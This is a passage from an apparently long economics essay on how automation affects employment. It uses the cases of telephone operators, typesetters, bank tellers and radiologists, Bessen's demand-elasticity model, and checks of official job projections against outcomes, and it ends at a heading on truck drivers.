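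If using matching technologies saved nothing, the integral task would be the best one to automate first, because a single machine would reduce costs in every activity. A task's role in every activity can therefore make it seem the obvious one to automate and also protect it from automation.

The model shows how a long delay can arise but not how long it will be, and nobody has measured how much AT&T gained from matching technologies. The evidence for the model is partly historical and partly from changes in the workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after they changed to dial. The number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 per cent, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose. This fits a company that had to reorganise around the machine, although any new equipment would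 have needed mechanics.

### The long wait in small towns

The second explanation is that the machine saved far more in large exchanges. As networks grew, operators had to learn more switchboard positions and pass more calls to one another, so Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Mechanising a network of 10,000 subscribers would then save about 100 times as much as mechanising one of 1,000, whereas in most industries ten times as many customers would bring only about ten times the saving.

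The spread of dial across cities matches this account.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share partly or fully on dial by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

Cities where more young women already had jobs, and where operators might have been harder to recruit, did not automate sooner. City size was the main influence on timing, and in 1940 more than 40 per cent of Americans lived in rural areas. As the equipment improved, it became worth installing in smaller places, and Catalina was the last to get it.

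Some of the early history fits the model less well. The independent companies that first bought Strowger's system used it mostly in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to provide an operator day and night. Small exchanges could gain from the machine too, because it saved the cost of staffing a quiet switchboard overnight, which the model does not include.

### Whether AT&T is a special case

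Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation did not discourage mechanisation at AT&T, which was a regulated monopoly for most of this period, although a company with few competitors may feel little pressure to cut costs. Regulators limited AT&T's return on capital, so the company could justify higher prices by investing more, and newspapers often reported price rises when a city changed to dial. With its margins limited, AT&T could increase its profits mainly by adding customers, and the manual switchboard held back growth. Monopoly also gave the company the scale to spread the cost of new equipment.

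Feigenbaum and Gross also note that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and that Australia took from 1912 to 1991. These comparisons suggest that American regulation did not cause the slow mechanisation, but they are little evidence about the effect of competition, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they have no competitive telephone industry to compare with AT&T. They think competition would probably have slowed mechanisation by splitting the market, and they cite a study in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

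### What happened to the operators

Telephone operator jobs disappeared slowly across the country but abruptly in each city. The figures below come from US censuses, as compiled in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). The column for young women is calculated from shares reported in the paper.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of these, white US-born women aged 16 to 25 | Operators in other industries |
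|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,200 |

In the 1920s dial spread to almost a third of AT&T's telephones, but the number of operators in the industry rose by 35 per cent because the network was growing so quickly. In the 1930s the number of young women in the job fell by 61 per cent, while the number of other operators in the industry rose. The remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, was more complex and went to more experienced staff. Hotels, hospitals and large firms were also hiring operators for their own switchboards. The occupation as a whole therefore shrank by only 5 per cent in the decade when machines eliminated most of its entry-level jobs, and a backtest based on its total employment would have detected almost no displacement.

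Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect of the machines by comparing cities that had changed to dial by 1940 with cities that had not. They found the dates of the changes in AT&T's records and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages. After a city changed to dial, the number of young women working as operators there immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

A later re-analysis, *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora, 2026), reduced the estimated average effect from a fall of about 46 per cent to one of about 36 per cent (−0.62 to −0.45 log points) by adjusting for each city's population in 1910. The original study had adjusted for population in the same census year as the outcome. Operator employment was already growing faster in cities that were about to change to dial, and the original adjustment hid most of this growth because the cities themselves were growing.

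The 1910 figures also make the result less secure. In the original version, it would hold even if the two groups of cities had drifted apart after the change by 2.15 times as much as in the earlier period when they drifted apart most. With the 1910 figures, it would hold only up to 0.70 times as much. The conclusion that the machines reduced operator employment holds in both versions. If the earlier growth would otherwise have continued, the machines may have removed more jobs than either estimate implies. Arora re-examined only the number of operators, not what happened to individual women.

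Young women who entered the labour market after the change seem to have found other work. The share of employed young women working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the proportion of young women with jobs, but their estimate is imprecise. They can rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs only at about the 10 per cent significance level, not the usual 5 per cent. Replacement jobs were scarcer in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

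Women who were already operators did worse, whereas today's concern is that AI mainly reduces hiring of the young. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to link women across censuses even if their surnames had changed at marriage. They traced about 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city changed to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry a decade later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

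Company memos put staff turnover at up to 40 per cent a year. At that rate, only about a third of the operators employed at the start of a two-year preparation would still have been there at the end, so AT&T might have been expected to shed most of these workers without dismissals. But the women who had stayed longest had made the job a career, and they had the most to lose.

### Typesetters and elevator operators

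Computers spread much faster through typesetting, the work of arranging letters for printing, by hand or by machine. According to trade reports collected by Grunwald (1971), the number of computerised typesetting installations worldwide rose from 77 earlier in the 1960s to 1,093 in 1969, about 900 of them in the United States. By one report's estimate, the first 20 machines of a single model, installed between 1967 and 1969, could set every book published in the country in a year.

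Typesetting was probably automated quickly for two reasons. A typesetter received a manuscript and produced a page, so a printer could change that step without readers having to do anything differently. A few machines could also do the work of a whole industry, because one company could set type for many publishers. Telephone switching, by contrast, had to happen in each town, so every small exchange needed its own equipment.

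Cheaper software later changed who did the work. Vault's *Industry Outlook*, a guide for job seekers, reports that workers who had mastered computerised processes largely replaced typesetters, and that customers now do much of the layout themselves. The fall in the number of typesetters therefore reflects both lost jobs and work that moved to other occupations, or to people whose job titles don't mention it. Desktop publishers, the newer specialists who lay out pages on computers, have also become rare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their number at about 4,600 and projects a further fall of 14.5 per cent.

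Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found a similar pattern across detailed US occupations since 1980. Occupations that used computers grew faster than others, even when their work was highly routine. Part of that growth came from taking work from other occupations, so a technology that eliminates jobs in one occupation may appear in the statistics as growth in another.

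James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, counted how many occupations automation has eliminated completely. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010 (Charter, *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*). Another 32 disappeared because demand fell, and five because their technology became obsolete (Fox News, *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*). Boarding-house keepers are an example of falling demand, and telegraph operators of obsolescence (World Economic Forum, *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*, 2017).

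The count is often cited as reassurance, but an occupation that lost 95 per cent of its jobs to machines would still count as a survivor. Switchboard operators, for example, are not on the list, despite their heavy losses in recent years. The count shows that complete disappearance is a poor test of a forecast, because almost no occupation would meet it within the forecaster's lifetime.

Elevator operators also lasted a long time after a machine could replace them. According to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to feel comfortable using one. A building owner could have installed one without changing much else about the business, so passengers' unease, rather than a web of connected activities, can explain the delay.

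### What predicts the speed

The best early sign that a task will be automated quickly is that other tasks do not depend on it. Washing machines replaced people who did laundry by hand, and nothing else had to change. Robots that scan shop shelves for missing products are similarly easy to introduce. A robot waiter is much harder to introduce, because serving food has to fit in with taking orders, clearing tables, bringing the bill and the pace of the kitchen.

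Feigenbaum and Gross give several other examples of tasks that proved hard to automate separately. When shops adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s, they also needed inventory software, new packaging from suppliers and trained staff. When the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices. Shipping containers replaced dockworkers only after huge spending on ships and ports. Cash machines also changed what bank branches did. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for bottlenecks that develop where many activities pass through the same point. They see the same contrast in AI, which firms adopted fairly quickly for narrow problems such as detecting financial fraud and more slowly for complex ones such as drug discovery.

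Exposure scores miss these dependencies because they rate tasks one at a time. O*NET lists what workers in an occupation do but not how much other people's work depends on it, so one task could take five years to automate and another with the same score could take fifty. Researchers could ask firms about the dependencies, but some only become apparent when a firm tries to change how it works. For example, mechanical switching in large cities may not have worked without letters on telephone dials, which seem obvious now.

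The employer's scale and the machine's cost are easier to measure in advance. When equipment has a high fixed cost, large employers adopt it first, and the work lasts longest where it is spread over many small sites. As the price falls, smaller sites adopt it one after another. Technology that many customers can share, such as computerised typesetting, avoids much of this delay. So does software that costs little to install at one more workplace, unless the workplace has to reorganise to use it.

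Regulation can slow automation or speed it up. AT&T needed approval for new prices and faced hearings over lost jobs, but the limit on its profits also rewarded investment in equipment. Forecasters therefore have to consider what a particular rule encourages, because regulation alone is not evidence of delay.

Customers have the most influence on how long an automatable job lasts when automation requires them to do something new or to trust a machine with their safety. Some telephone subscribers resented having to dial their own calls, and some firms may have hired secretaries to do it for them. Customers may willingly take over work if they gain something from it, such as control over the layout of their own documents.

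Even when measured well, these features predict timing only roughly. Population was by far the strongest predictor of when a city got dial service, but alone it explained only about a fifth of the variation. Among cities that changed by 1940, a city with twice the population of another changed only about a year earlier on average. Local managers made the final decision, sometimes for reasons of their own. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away with the same technology available, kept its operators until March 1939.

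## Why employment can rise before it falls: cloth, steel and bank tellers

In the 1920s the US telephone industry hired more operators even as dial telephones spread, because the network was growing so fast. Automation can also cause growth by making a product cheaper, so that people buy more of it. If they buy enough, an industry can automate and keep hiring for decades. A forecaster who ranked its workers as highly exposed would look wrong until customers had as much of the product as they wanted.

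### How a lower price can add jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the effect in a few steps:

1. Each worker makes A units, so L workers make A × L.
2. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a unit, p = w / A, where w is the wage.
3. Firms make as much as customers buy at that price, D(p), so they need L = D(p) / A workers.
4. If the demand elasticity has a constant value e, purchases are proportional to p^(−e). The price falls in step with productivity, so purchases are also proportional to A^e.

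Dividing A^e by A gives the result:

L ∝ A^(e − 1)

In the earlier example of 100 workers, productivity doubles (A = 2), and employment rises by 41 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5 but falls by 29 per cent if it is 0.5. The elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls, and faster productivity growth speeds up the change, so faster automation creates jobs faster where demand is elastic. Two occupations with the same exposure can therefore move in opposite directions, and a more exposed occupation may grow more than a less exposed one.

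The threshold of 1 assumes that labour is the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a product, doubling productivity cuts the price by only a quarter, but purchases still have to double to keep everyone employed. That takes an elasticity of about 2.4. The formula also assumes that people still do some of the work. If machines do all of it, higher sales create no jobs, though Bessen considers that case rare.

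### Cloth, steel and cars

US cotton mills adopted the power loom from 1814. Over the nineteenth century their output per hour of labour rose nearly thirtyfold, and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour at the end as at the start. Steel employment grew in the same way after American firms adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, as did car employment after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

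Employment later fell in textiles, steel and cars, though it peaked nearly a century later in cars than in textiles. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) counts 350,000 production workers in cotton and synthetic textiles in 1950 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel the number fell from 550,000 to 100,000. Productivity in textiles and steel grew about as fast while employment was rising as while it was falling, so a sudden burst of automation does not explain the decline.

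Customers' response to prices had changed. Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand at the beginning and end of each series, and describes the results as very rough. The table also shows the change in jobs that the formula implies if productivity rises by 10 per cent.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on jobs | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
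| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

### Why demand stops responding

Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so when the price fell further, they bought little more.

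In the model behind this account, each possible use of a product has a value to the buyer, and people buy the product for every use worth more than its price. While the price is high, a small cut adds many new uses relative to the few existing ones, so demand is elastic. Once the price is low, few uses remain to be added.

To see the effect on jobs, suppose the uses of cloth are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly. At a price of 80, people buy cloth only for the 20 per cent of uses worth more than that. If the labour in each unit is proportional to the price, employment is proportional to 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table repeats the calculation for other prices and scales the results so that the highest employment is 100.

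| Price | Uses people pay for | Elasticity | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 36 |
| 80 | 20% | 4 | 64 |
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.25 | 64 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 36 |

Employment rises and then falls even though the technology does the same thing throughout. Bessen proves that the pattern also appears when the values follow a bell curve or one of several other common distributions, provided the price starts high enough.

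One earlier explanation for the decline of manufacturing jobs is that productivity grows faster in factories than elsewhere, so factories need a shrinking share of workers. But productivity also grew faster in nineteenth-century cotton mills than on grain farms, and the mills were gaining workers. Another explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they grow richer. That fits the twentieth century but not the nineteenth, when cloth was already a necessity and sales rose sharply. Bessen puts more weight on prices because they moved much further than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, income per person rose thirtyfold, while the price of cotton cloth, after inflation, fell to about a thousandth of its 1810 level.

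In Bessen's model, productivity alone accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per person in each industry. This close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because both quantities moved smoothly for a century or more and Bessen chose the shape of the curve already knowing the outcome. Three industries are also a small sample, and all three make goods.

The model no longer fits textiles after 1995 or steel after 1982, when imports of finished products such as clothing and machinery grew. Bessen used it to estimate that productivity growth without enough extra demand accounted for 71 per cent of the jobs lost in textiles and 80 per cent of those lost in steel between 1950 and 2011. For textiles after 1995, the share is only 35 per cent, and most of the other losses followed the collapse of the American clothing factories that had bought the cloth.

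Bessen also used the model to predict that, if people already have most of the manufactured goods they want, computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than in other industries. Employment data from 1984 to 2007 fit this prediction. Average levels of computer use were associated with employment growth about 1 per cent a year faster outside manufacturing and about 3 per cent a year slower within it. When Bessen allowed for fixed differences between industries, computer use was associated with slower growth in both sectors, though the gap remained. The evidence for a difference between the sectors is therefore stronger than the evidence that computers add jobs.

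### Cash machines and the growth of branches

Bank tellers are the usual modern example of the same effect. Chemical Bank installed the first US cash machine at a Long Island branch in 1969, according to the blog Conversable Economist. Citibank made the first large investment in the machines in 1977. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller (Oks, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, 2026). Between 1985 and 2002 the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000 (econlife, *Creative Destruction from ATMs*, 2015).

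Bessen's explanation, which David Autor and other economists adopted, is that machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. According to Autor's figures, quoted by Oks, the number of tellers per urban branch fell by more than a third from 1988 to 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. Tellers also took on new work, such as selling credit cards and loans. If the changes had been exactly a third and 40 per cent, urban branches would have ended up with 7 per cent fewer tellers, so the new branches offset most of the job losses from automation but not necessarily all of them.

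New branches also opened because many states relaxed their limits on branch banking in the 1980s and 1990s. If tellers accounted for half the cost of running a branch, cutting their number by a third would reduce that cost by a sixth, and an elasticity of demand of about 1.8 would be enough to produce 40 per cent more branches. If tellers accounted for only a quarter of the cost, the elasticity would have to be about 3.9, higher than Bessen's estimate for steel in 1860. Including the cost of the machines raises both figures. Unless tellers made up a very large part of a branch's costs, deregulation probably accounts for much of the increase.

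econlife concludes that cash machines increased the number of tellers, but the longer record leaves room for doubt. The Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a case study from the University of Michigan, puts the number in 1970 at just under 300,000. If the two sources are comparable, teller jobs grew by about two-thirds in the 15 years before 1985, when machines were still fairly scarce, and by 5 per cent in the next 17 years, when machines multiplied nearly sixfold. Machines that held back growth would leave the same record as machines that created a little of it.

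### Counting the decline

Published counts of tellers since 2000 differ by a factor of about two. The table compares the US employer survey, which covers full-time and part-time staff, with a count of full-time tellers from the household survey. The employer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its editions for May 2004, May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023. The household figures come from the *Employed full time* series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

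| Year | All tellers (employer survey) | Full-time tellers (household survey) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |

The employer survey is the better guide to total teller jobs, since about 27 per cent of tellers worked part time in 2010 and the household survey reaches few tellers in any month. Long comparisons in the employer survey have weaknesses, but a fall of 44 per cent in 16 years is far too large to result from how jobs are classified. There were still about 560,000 teller jobs in 2010, roughly the level of the mid-2000s. The long decline came after 2010, although the peak was earlier.

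The choice of series has led to a dispute. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told The New York Times that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine appeared. Oks, a blogger who relies on the full-time figures, replies that it has far fewer. Vance is narrowly right if all tellers are counted. The latest edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook page *Tellers* gives 339,200 jobs in 2025, compared with just under 300,000 in 1970. But Vance cited tellers to argue that technology mostly makes workers more productive without replacing them, and teller employment since 2007 is poor support for that.

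### Did the phone do it?

Oks accepts Bessen's account of the cash machine but argues that smartphone banking ended the teller's job. The cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks inside branches that customers still visited, so banks still needed tellers. Smartphone banking removed the reason to visit. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, makes the same argument and reports that the share of bank customers who mainly used branches fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025. Schickling also cites as a cause a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink.

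The timing broadly fits. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan find in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that the number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by about 20,000 by 2023. Closures have exceeded openings every year since 2010.

The timing of teller job losses does not by itself rule out the 2008 financial crisis as a cause. Oks dismisses the crisis because teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. That is true of the full-time series (332,000 and 342,000), but the series fell to 283,000 in 2011. The employer survey shows 64,000 fewer tellers in 2011 than in 2007, about a quarter of the decline to 2023. Branch numbers were near their peak in those years, so closures cannot explain the early losses, and the recession probably explains some of them. It does not explain the other three-quarters well, because those losses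 came after 2011 and continued long after banks had recovered.

Better evidence comes from which branches closed. Narayanan and colleagues sorted branches by how readily their customers move money to get better interest rates. In the most recent years, banks closed about 5 per cent of branches a year where customers were most responsive to rates and less than 2 per cent where they were least responsive. The gap was smaller before the crisis. The responsive customers tend to be younger and better educated, and they took up mobile banking quickly. This supports Oks, but these customers are also less profitable for a bank, so some of the branches might have closed even if everyone had kept visiting them.

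Covid then accelerated the closures, and more than 4,000 branches closed in 2020. Branch visits, measured by mobile phone location data, fell steeply between 2019 and 2021, most of all in areas with financially sophisticated residents. Mergers are a less likely cause of the closures, because the number of banks had been falling for decades while the number of branches rose.

Branch closures account for about half of the teller jobs lost between 2011 and 2023, and fewer tellers per branch account for the rest. The number of branches fell by 22 per cent, from about 90,000 to about 70,000. The number of tellers fell from 544,150 to 340,820, so the average per branch fell by 20 per cent, from about 6.0 to about 4.9. The calculation is rough because the branch count leaves out credit unions, which also employ tellers. Both averages are far below the 13 tellers per branch that Oks gives for the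 years when cash machines had spread everywhere, which suggests that the older figures cover larger branches.

The fall in tellers per branch fits Oks's account if fewer visitors meant fewer staff, but other changes could also have reduced the number of tellers. Banks have installed machines that handle more of a teller's work, and some let one teller serve customers at several sites by video. Banks have also renamed the job. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, finds that "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who are expected to sell loans and other products, have partly replaced tellers. A worker who moves into one of these jobs may still work at the branch but no longer be counted as a teller, though Kiernan finds that only 4 per cent of tellers move up to better-paid jobs such as loan officer.

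Oks overstates the contrast between the phone and the cash machine by calling the phone entirely unrelated to the teller's job. A customer who deposits a cheque by photographing it is using a machine to do something a teller used to do. Mobile banking therefore displaced tellers by taking over some of their work as well as by making some of it unnecessary.

Oks and Bessen disagree less than the title of Oks's essay suggests. Bessen's formula describes how customers buy more of a product as its price falls, and Bessen says it can be used over long periods only if the product has no close substitute that is improving quickly. Cloth met that condition, since wool and linen barely changed while cotton became cheap. Branch banking met it until customers could bank by phone. After that, a cheaper branch no longer brought in enough customers to keep its tellers, because banking by phone was free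 and always available.

### Official forecasts for tellers

In the March 2012 edition of *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics named online and mobile banking as a reason for falling demand and expected the number of bank branches to grow more slowly. It still projected that teller jobs would grow by 1 per cent, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020. The employer survey of May 2020 found 423,570, a quarter fewer than projected.

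The Bureau of Labor Statistics had described the right mechanism from 2012 and was projecting a fall in teller jobs within a few years, but it kept underestimating how quickly customers would stop coming. The website CareerPlanner reproduces the Bureau's projection of an 8 per cent fall by 2026 from a 2016 base of 502,700 jobs. By 2025 the fall was already about a third. A later edition of the Bureau's *Tellers* projected a fall of 17 per cent from 2020 to 2030, and the employer survey had recorded a larger one by 2023. The current projection is a fall of 13 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

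### What a ranking by tasks leaves out

Bank tellers count cash and record deposits by following explicit rules, so a ranking of occupations by routine tasks would have placed them high in 1985, 2002 and 2011. Teller employment rose slightly in the years after 1985, rose by 15 per cent from 2002 to 2007, and fell by more than a third after 2011. The list of tasks does not explain these different outcomes.

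Demand is the first omission, and it is hard to add. Economists can estimate an elasticity from past price changes, but the estimate holds only near the prices they observed. In the invented cloth example, demand has an elasticity of 4 at a price of 80. If productivity doubled and the price fell to 40, a forecaster who treated that elasticity as fixed would expect employment to grow to eight times its level. It would actually grow by half, because at 40 people have already bought cloth for most of its valuable uses. Bessen suggests asking whether a technology serves a large unmet need. That is a sensible question for software or medical scans, but it can at best predict the direction of the change in employment, not its size. Bessen limits the argument to the next ten or twenty years because a market with plenty of unmet need today may be saturated by then.

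A list of an occupation's tasks also leaves out much of the setting in which people do them. To foresee what happened to bank tellers, a forecaster would have had to ask why customers came to the branch and what might keep them at home. Customers could stay home because of devices they had bought for other reasons, and a score for how easily counting cash could be automated would not have reflected those devices.

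Oks generalises from this case that technology rarely displaces people when it only takes over tasks within an existing way of working, and expects little displacement from AI until firms reorganise around it. Schickling also thinks AI is still at the stage of the cash machine. But one occupation is weak evidence for a general rule, and typesetting is a counterexample, because it was automated rapidly with little reorganisation.

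## Expert predictions about named occupations: radiologists, drivers, translators

In many of the best-known predictions about automation, an expert says machines will soon take over a particular job, sometimes giving a date. These predictions are easier to check than exposure scores, which rank hundreds of occupations by formula, but people usually remember only the most striking ones.

### Growth in the occupations said to be at risk

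*Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, avoided that problem by collecting every occupation used as an example in four widely cited works: Frey and Osborne's paper, a McKinsey report, *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and *Rise of the Robots* by Martin Ford. The Bureau had figures for 27 of the occupations, which together employed about a fifth of US workers. Radiologists were also on the list, but their numbers came from the American Medical Association.

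Handel divided the 27 occupations into two groups. Ten, including truck drivers, translators and janitors, had lost little work to earlier computers, so a sudden fall in their employment would suggest that robots and AI were the cause. The other 17, including cashiers, journalists and telemarketers, had already lost tasks to websites, office software and self-service. Handel compared each group's employment growth in 2008–18 with its growth in the previous decade and with the Bureau's projections from 2009.

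| Group | Growth 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations exposed mainly to newer technology | 10.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| 17 occupations also affected by earlier computers | 7.1% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All 27 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| All US occupations | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The figures for 2008–18 leave out public relations specialists, and those for 1999–2009 leave out self-employed workers, so small differences between the decades mean little. But the ten occupations that should have shown the effect of the new technology most clearly grew about twice as fast as total employment. The other group fell 4.4 percentage points short of its projection, but total employment also fell 3.5 points short, so most of the group's shortfall probably came from the weak economy.

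Handel found no break in the trend and offers several reasons:

- **Varied jobs:** One title covers many kinds of work. Software may replace accountants who mainly prepare tax returns and leave others unaffected.
- **Changing tasks:** When a machine takes over one task, employers often give the worker others.
- **Growing demand:** Online shopping brought so much work to warehouses that they hired more people even as they installed robots.
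- **Population growth:** More people buy more goods and services, which raises employment in most occupations.
- **Slow adoption:** Firms take up new technology gradually, and they may shrink by not replacing people who leave.

Handel attributes the declines that did occur mostly to older causes. Telemarketing jobs fell by half between 2008 and 2018, mainly because of caller ID and "do not call" registers, and programming jobs fell by 41 per cent, mainly because of offshoring. These explanations come from the Bureau's research and are plausible, but employment totals cannot confirm them. Handel acknowledges that the effects of old and new computing are hard to separate.

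Steep declines were also rare. Between 1999 and 2018, 81 of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. Typists lost 80 per cent and telephone operators 90 per cent, both to technology that was decades old by then. Handel's data end by 2019, so they do not capture the effects of language models.

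### The official projections against the outcomes

The Bureau's projection for the whole list, 7.8 per cent, was close to the actual 7.5 because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Handel nonetheless takes this as a reason for confidence in the projections for 2029.

| Occupation | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
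| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Freight and stock labourers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Surgeons | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The Bureau correctly predicted that employment of journalists, programmers and telemarketers would fall, but it fell far more than the Bureau expected. The Bureau later underestimated the fall for bank tellers too. It also expected the named occupations to grow more slowly than the workforce, but they grew slightly faster.

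The projections did better at ordering the occupations. For the 26 occupations with complete figures, the rank correlation between projected and actual growth works out at 0.53. The figure for Frey and Osborne's scores was only about 0.15 to 0.26 in the US tests, although those tests covered other occupations and years. The Bureau's economists consider demand and past trends as well as technology, which probably explains much of the difference.

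An even simpler forecast would have done better still. Ranking the same 26 occupations by their growth in 1999–2009, and assuming the order would repeat, gives a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. The comparison slightly favours this method because the two periods overlap by a year. Still, an occupation's recent growth reflects all the influences on it, including trade, fashion and law, while an automation score reflects only one. But extrapolation misses turning points. Employment of loan officers, for example, grew by 49 per cent in the first decade and shrank by 3.5 per cent in the second.

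### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. That year a leading radiology journal published a paper arguing that the specialty might disappear within a few years. Both predictions assumed that AI would read scans better than doctors, that hospitals would let it do so, and that they would then need fewer radiologists.

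AI quickly became capable of narrow tasks in radiology. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Reading whatever scan comes in is much harder. Gans, an economist who was in the room when Hinton spoke, writes that AI has done well in the minority of cases where detecting something takes effort and the data are clean. Someone also has to know which model to use for which question. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, adds that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a different hospital uses it.

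Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, disputes this. Hinton has since said that his prediction concerned only image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

Radiology has adopted AI more slowly than the technology allowed. Regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for the field, but Mousa found that only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software read scans alone would lose that income, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a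 missed diagnosis.

Employment has grown, contrary to the prediction. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists had risen by about 10 per cent in ten years. Headcount alone is weak evidence, because training places limit entry to the profession, so hospitals could want fewer radiologists for years before the number fell. A fall in demand would appear sooner in vacancies and pay, but employers had 7,469 vacancies open in May 2026, and average pay rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to $571,000. Training programmes have not followed Hinton's advice. They offered 1,208 places in 2025, a record, and 1,241 in 2026, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a company blog.

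By Handel's figures, the number of radiologists treating patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 36,610 in 2013, then barely grew, reaching 37,068 in 2019. AI is an unlikely cause, because the slowdown began three years before Hinton's prediction and four years before CheXNet.

How radiologists spend their time explains much of this. According to Mousa, they spend 36 per cent of it interpreting images and most of the rest on patients, teaching and administration. If AI halved the time needed to read each scan and changed nothing else, the total time per case would fall by 18 per cent. Radiologists' caseload rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would still need slightly more radiologists than before (0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025), assuming that the other work grows in line with the number of cases. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the extra demand to AI tools that made scans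 cheaper and faster to produce, and part to an ageing population and wider health insurance.

Herpfer concludes that most jobs are probably fairly safe in the medium run unless AI can do all of their tasks. But radiology is an unusually favourable case for that conclusion. Insurance rules require a doctor, demand was rising for other reasons, and long training slows changes in the supply of doctors. Few occupations in which AI can do most of the tasks have all three protections.

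### Truck drivers

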